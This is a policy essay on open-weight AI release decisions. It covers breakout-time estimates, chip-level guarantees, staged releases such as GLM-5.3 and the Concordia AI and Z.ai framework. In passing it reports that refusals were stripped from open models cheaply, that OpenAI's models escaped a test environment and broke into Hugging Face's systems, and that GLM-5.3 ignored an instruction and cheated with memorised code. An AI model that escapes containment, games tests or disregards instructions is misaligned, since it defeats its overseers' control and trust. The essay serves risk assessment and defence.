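Scher and colleagues also raise the objection that matters most for latent capability, which is that a country that left the agreement might advance too quickly for others to stop it, because the chips would still exist. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could stretch the breakout time to a decade or more. They rejected that option to preserve safe uses of AI and rely on verification and enforcement instead. In Gan's terms, they are betting that monitoring will stay cheap enough as the breakout time shrinks. Tracking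 new chips doesn't stop their number from growing, so the bet gets riskier every year unless the agreement also limits production.

### Requiring notice before withdrawal

A country that wants to leave an agreement may do so openly. Finke recommends an agreement that runs for five years and can continue for another two. States could withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to rival the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead.

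Requiring notice before withdrawal doesn't reduce latent capability, but it gives other countries more time. If a departing country needs six months to break out and first waits out a four-month notice period, its rivals have ten months in total. The rule imposes little burden and has many precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. About 72% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites require more than four months.

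A country that cheats would not give notice before breaking its promise, and an honest one could use the four-month notice period to hire researchers, buy chips and prepare its software. A right to leave may also weaken a promise, and Finke would omit it if no outside country had a realistic chance of building leading AI. Published weights undermine his reasoning about timing. An outside country that already has chips could download a strong model and catch up before the signatories' notice period ended, because it would not need to build a data centre.

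### Building the limits into chips

Governments could also try to make existing chips unusable for forbidden work. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips enclosed in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could report what the chip is doing or block it from breaking agreed rules. As long as the protection held, a country could own a million chips without being able to train a forbidden model on them.

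Of all these remedies, this one comes closest to removing latent capability while keeping the hardware useful, but it would take years. The rival countries would have to agree on a design, since each would fear a hidden weakness that the other could exploit. They might design it together, or use two processors, one from each side, whose results must match before the chip gives an output. Inspectors would then have to oversee the factories, track the chips and keep a register of older ones that lack the protection.

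Tampering with chips is the main worry. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished chip in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, this check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so the check is useful against large projects. But a few altered chips would be enough for illegal fine-tuning, and a single one might be enough to steal a model's weights. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, and people could fine-tune the smaller models on older chips or gaming hardware, which the plan would probably exempt.

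### Promising restraint instead

If nobody can make a believable promise not to build powerful AI, a government could instead promise not to use it to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explore how the United States might do this to keep a frightened rival from attacking before America becomes too strong.

The promise allows both latent capability and the capability itself, but tries to reduce the fear that the capability causes. The government could make public pledges that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, or take steps that make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult. The government would be less free to threaten others, which Patell and Guest think is worth accepting to avoid a war with another great power.

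A country with overwhelming power might gain so much by breaking its promise that no ordinary penalty would deter it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Leaders also change, so even a sincere promise today is weak evidence of how a later leader would use that power. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that Fearon described.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If a rival doubts that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, that the United States will gain that power first, or that it would want to abuse it, a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. The approach seems most useful for a government that others already half believe, much as Japan's alliance and open plants support its nuclear promise. It offers much less protection against published weights, because a government can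 promise restraint only for itself, not for the people who download a model from one of its companies.

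## How can a release be assessed by what it brings within reach?

A developer can assess a release by estimating how soon each kind of actor could reach a specific dangerous capability, with and without the weights, and whether defenders could respond before then. Some developers already do parts of this by retraining their own models to see how dangerous they become, comparing them with rivals' models, or giving defenders early access. They less often use the test scores to estimate how many months an actor would need.

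### What developers have asked

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI investigated whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. Its answer about fine-tuning relied on the tests by Wallace and colleagues, in which the fine-tuned model mostly scored no higher than o3.

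A developer needs to ask both the question about fine-tuning, which concerns latent capability, and the question about other open models, which concerns marginal risk. But OpenAI asked about marginal risk only in biology, where gpt-oss was strongest.

The assessment of marginal risk also depended on timing, and gpt-oss might have looked more dangerous if OpenAI had assessed it a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little because these two models had advanced so far.

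Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) read an early draft of the fine-tuning study and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 recommendations they marked as urgent. Reviewing a method takes far fewer resources than repeating the training, but it can't show how much further another team would have got.

Thinking Machines Lab asked whether its Inkling model was safe and whether the surrounding ecosystem was ready for it. The ecosystem means the organisations that would have to patch software or catch attacks, and the research they depend on. The company's rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. A model it holds back today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

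Thinking Machines Lab's own staff tested what Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small knew about weapons and hacking, whether they could use that knowledge, and how they handled harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could be made to do. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says testers used versions with suppressed refusals to "estimate latent capability".

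The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It based the decision mainly on this marginal risk, because neither model was among the most capable. But it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, would make an existing harmful capability easier to use. This is better than comparing scores alone, because models also differ in the hardware they need. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, but a compressed copy runs on four of Nvidia's B300 chips, while the recommended set-up for Kimi K3 is 64 or more chips.

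The company published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 with a model card that gives no scores for weapons knowledge or hacking skill. It published a longer account of the assessment on 31 July. By then nobody could have reversed the release, whatever outside readers found in the account. The company was more cautious with the smaller model, holding back its weights until testing was complete, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

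### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai then offered wider access through its servers. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest hacking models for longer, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both require organisations to register before using them.

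A two-week delay can't lengthen anyone's breakout time by more than two weeks, so its value depended on what the partners could learn and fix before it ended.

GLM-5.3 is also evidence of how capable GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published on 16 June, could become with further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that the two models share the same base and that every improvement came from further training. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, the number of tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105 out of 869.

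Anyone with Z.ai's staff, data and computing power could therefore probably have trained the GLM-5.2 weights to be much better at hacking as soon as they were released. This isn't certain, because Z.ai may have begun the extra training before June, and may have started from an internal copy instead of the published one. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. That was a fair description of the released model, but five weeks later Z.ai announced a model built on the same base that was far better at hacking.

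Z.ai also admitted that the model's cyber skill had grown faster than the company expected. If a developer can misjudge its own model, outsiders should leave wide margins of error in their forecasts.

Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and removed most of its refusals with about 2,200 chip-hours of computing, which cost around $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests and lost little of its ability. Anthropic published this on 29 September, a month after the weights came out. CAISI judged on 17 September that GLM-5.3 had very high cyber capability for an open model, which was also too late to affect the release.

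### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published a framework for deciding when to release open weights. Tse and colleagues assess a release on four dimensions:

- deployment environment: where people run the model and who oversees them
- threat source: who or what could cause harm with it
- enabling capability: what the model can do without extra safeguards
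- societal resilience: how well society could withstand the harm and recover

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. Weights that are too dangerous to release now may therefore become acceptable later, if defences improve faster than methods of misuse.

Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all four together instead of setting a test for each. This allows for differences between cases, but two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had made a mistake. Estimates of time are easier to check because someone can later repeat the training and time it.

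The framework sorts actors into four tiers. The examples in the last column are rough matches and don't come from the framework.

| Tier | Means | A real example of about that effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software and published tricks for avoiding refusals | Asking GLM-5.2 for an attack without giving a malicious reason |
| Skilled developers | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for under $500 |
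| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning and the engineering of AI agents | Removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Z.ai's own further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2 |

A developer can't publish weights to one tier and withhold them from another. Altered copies can also pass from one tier to another.

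Real attackers don't always fit a tier. They might be a wealthy cult with no machine-learning skill or a gifted student with no money, so Zhang rates each of an attacker's resources separately. He wants testers to fix these ratings before they begin, much as medical researchers register a plan of analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer that gets an alarming result can decide that the attacker was unrealistic.

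A finding is also more useful when it names the kind of attacker, because a government can act on that more easily than on a general statement that risks remain. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Why open weights need lower limits

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Users of a closed model get it with safeguards and monitoring in place, so its developer can assess it in that form. The developer of an open model has to consider the most capability that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights.

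They leave the size of the difference to judgment, but a simple calculation can give a first estimate:

release-day limit = dangerous score − gain from further training − margin for later methods

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it scores 50% on some test. If further training typically adds 20 points and methods discovered later might add another 10, an open model should score no more than 20% on release day. A well-guarded closed model could score much higher. The gains will differ between models, so a developer should test how much further training raises its own model's score, where it can.

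The framework then places each model in one of three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, with ordinary documentation and follow-up. Yellow models call for restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers. Developers suspend the release of red models. The green standard is demanding because the remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions.

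A staged release that ends with publishing the weights is safe only if the model has become green by then. Vetting and monitoring can manage a yellow model only while the developer controls access, and publication ends that control. Since the weights stay the same, the model can become green only through better defences or new evidence that the risk was lower than it seemed. GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues use as an example of staging, would have had to meet the green standard on 28 August. Anthropic's later tests give reason to doubt that it did.

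The framework also leaves out the risk that a model escapes human control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and would add the risk if such evidence appeared. One possible reason is that closed models can escape too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

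Critics may reply that a company can stop running a closed model, but nobody can switch off every copy of a published one. Waiting for evidence is also a poor policy when the decision can't be reversed. Z.ai's own model has already shown a small warning sign. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, and it repeatedly did so anyway, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This is far from escape, but such behaviour is more worrying in a model that is skilled at hacking.

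The omission is also unnecessary. Thinking Machines tested Inkling for deception and sabotage and found it well below the best models. The framework also adopts "red lines" from a companion document that cover loss of control, so a model could cross one without the framework explaining how openness affects the danger.

### What the law requires

Zhang points out that governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage these risks, without prescribing particular technical measures. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their governance and safety practices.

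According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice require providers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

That rule suits a company that retrains a model and sells the result. It gives much less protection against a criminal group that retrains one in private and reports to nobody. The original developer's assessment may then be the only one before harm occurs. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

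### Measuring what the weights can do

A breakout assessment starts with a named capability and named actors. Suppose a developer wants to publish a large programming model and worries that it could help people break into company networks. The developer defines the dangerous capability as completing half of a set of simulated attacks. It assumes that actors in the four tiers can spend $500, $5,000, $200,000 and $2 million respectively on further training. All the numbers in this example are invented.

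The test set should be private, because a high score on public code may exaggerate a model's skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in public code, and found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined.

The developer then retrains the model at several levels of spending and adds a margin for better methods that may appear after release. The margin here is ten points, about what the s1 method added to an existing model's score on science questions.

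| Spending on further training | Score with today's methods | Score with the ten-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 32% |
| $5,000 | 27% | 37% |
| $100,000 | 38% | 48% |
| $2 million | 56% | 66% |

Between $100,000 and $2 million, a twentyfold rise in spending adds 18 points. If each doubling within that range adds the same number of points, the cost of reaching 50% is

cost today = $100,000 × 20^(12/18) ≈ $740,000

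cost with the margin = $100,000 × 20^(2/18) ≈ $140,000

The margin cuts the cost to less than a fifth and brings the capability within a professional team's budget. A developer that left out the margin would have concluded that only well-resourced actors could acquire the capability.

The margin covers new methods at the same level of spending but not an actor who spends more, so the highest budget in the test matters. Z.ai's further training added 30 points on ExploitBench, a gain that an assessor could easily have missed after testing GLM-5.2 with only a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning.

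Besides money, the actor may need specialist data, staff who can run the training, and chips with enough memory to hold the model. Compression can reduce the memory needed, and KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, at 217 gigabytes. An assessor should check each requirement separately, because an actor with enough money can't always acquire a missing skill in time.

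### From capability to time

The developer now estimates how long each actor would take. Suppose a well-resourced actor needs two months to retrain the model and a professional team needs four. Skilled developers and ordinary users can't afford the training, so they wait for a professional team to post its altered version. A skilled developer then needs another month to get it working, for a total of five months, and an ordinary user needs another two, for a total of six.

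The next step is to account for substitutes. Suppose a rival will publish an equally good model in six months. Without this release, the lower three tiers would have to wait for that model, so their breakout times would be 10, 11 and 12 months. The well-resourced actor wouldn't wait, because it could build its own model in five months.

Measured lags between closed and open models give a starting point for estimating when a rival will publish. AISI found a lag in hacking of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and it now measures a shorter one. A company considering publishing a model as good as the best closed ones might now expect an open equivalent in four to seven months, or perhaps sooner if the lag keeps shrinking.

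The last number is the defenders' response time. Suppose they need two months to notice an attempt and decide what to do, and three months to repair the vulnerable software. The response window is the breakout time minus the three months for repairs, and it has to be at least two months.

The table compares three choices. Times are in months from the day of the decision, and the number in brackets is the response window, also in months.

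| Actor | No release | Full release now | Weights published after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced actor | 5 (2) | 2 (−1) | 5 (2) |
| Professional team | 10 (7) | 4 (1) | 7 (4) |
| Skilled developer | 11 (8) | 5 (2) | 8 (5) |
| Ordinary user | 12 (9) | 6 (3) | 9 (6) |

Full release gives defenders too little time against the two strongest tiers. Publishing the weights after three months leaves every actor with a breakout time of at least five months, which gives defenders enough time. A longer delay would not slow the well-resourced actor, which would build its own model by month five, and would slow the others by at most another three months, because the rival publishes at month six.

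The developer therefore chooses a staged release and gives selected defenders access immediately. If the defenders start repairs during those three months, the true position will be better than the table shows. The table also leaves out the benefits of release, which the developer would have to weigh against any remaining risk.

The most useful time for a review is just before the developer releases the weights. The developer should then check whether defenders have made the repairs, whether the rival has changed its plans, and whether new training methods have used up the ten-point margin. Tse and colleagues would also repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release changed materially.

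A review after publication can do less than one before it, because by then the developer can only warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove altered copies, and set a stricter limit for its next model.

A short staged release suits capabilities that defenders can counter within months. It achieves little when a response could take years, as with pandemic viruses. The realistic choices are then to withhold the weights, limit who gets them, or remove the capability before publishing.

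### When the estimates are uncertain

All these times are rough guesses, but even a wide range can be enough to make a decision if both ends lead to the same one. Suppose the well-resourced actor needs one to four months to retrain the model. The response window is then between −2 months and 1 month, so full release fails across the whole range.

The length of the delay is less certain. If retraining takes one month, publishing after three months gives a breakout time of four months and a window of only one month. The developer would have to wait four months rather than three. Because nobody can undo a release, it makes sense to plan for the shorter estimate unless waiting has serious drawbacks.

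The defenders' response time may be the hardest number to estimate, since it depends on thousands of organisations that the developer doesn't control. It matters most when attacks are quick. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40. For someone who already has such a model, breakout takes less than a day, so defence depends almost entirely on how fast people install the fix.

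### Who pays for the tests

A large developer can afford full worst-case testing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. A million-dollar fine-tuning test would have added about a quarter to that cost, though it would be a smaller share of the company's total spending on research and staff.

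The same test would be unreasonable for a small company that spends $50,000 adapting someone else's model, but the company can still do the cheaper parts. Dombrowski and colleagues published their tools for stripping safeguards and measuring the result, so even a small team can find out what its model does without refusals. The original developer could also publish its scores at each budget. If it had tested properly, the small company would then need to test only what its own changes had added.

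Worst-case testing is risky as well as costly, because testers deliberately create the most dangerous version of a model that they can. OpenAI kept its retrained versions of gpt-oss private, but a small company may have weaker security. Even a well-funded laboratory can fail to contain the models it tests, as happened when OpenAI's models escaped. Shared test centres, perhaps run by governments, would reduce the cost of testing and the number of places where such dangerous models exist.

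### The incentive to test weakly

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to test it weakly. A small budget, a clumsy training method or the assumption of an unskilled attacker will each produce a low score, which supports release. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk by not testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task. It finds that only OpenAI has committed to such tests, and that there is limited evidence it has followed through. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study suggests that at least one other company has adopted the practice.

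Official tests can also give little idea of what a determined attacker could do with a model's weights. CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2, for example, cover cleverly worded prompts, which is useful for a company choosing a model.

One remedy is for assessors to assume that an actor can reach the dangerous capability unless a test at that actor's budget shows otherwise. In the invented example, a developer that tested only up to $5,000 would have to treat professional teams and well-resourced actors as capable. This would give the developer a reason to test at higher budgets, since only those tests could produce a more favourable answer. It could still run a poor test at a higher budget, so outsiders would need to see the training method as well as the score.

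Outside testing also needs to happen before the weights are released. For GLM-5.2, CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after the weights came out, while for Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI published their results four days before release. Four days is enough time to issue a warning but hardly enough to train a worst-case version of the model. Giving outsiders the weights a month or two earlier would let them repeat the fine-tuning, though it would also delay a release that may turn out to be harmless.

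### Releases by other developers

A rival's release can suddenly make the table out of date. If the rival publishes after one month instead of six, the well-resourced actor can retrain the rival's model by month three, and the professional team can by month five. Holding back the original weights until month three then no longer slows either of them. The developer might as well publish if its model has real benefits, even though the world is now more dangerous than in the table's scenario.

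Two developers can also each use the other's planned release to justify their own. Suppose both plan to publish equally good models in six months, and a professional team would need four months to retrain either one. Each developer calculates that withholding its own model would not delay the team, which could retrain the other model and still reach the capability in ten months. Each therefore concludes that its release adds no risk. But if neither published, the team might need 24 months, so the two releases together would cut its breakout time by 14 months.

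Open models can also speed up the development of their successors. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Assessors who treat the next open model as an independent substitute will miss how earlier releases helped create it.

Developers could show this lost time by also reporting a fixed baseline. For example, a professional team might have needed 36 months at the start of 2025, with that time falling to 10 months just before a new release and to 4 months afterwards. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress calls for a different threshold.

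A government or a group of developers could go further and set a minimum breakout time. It would then have to decide which releases must wait.
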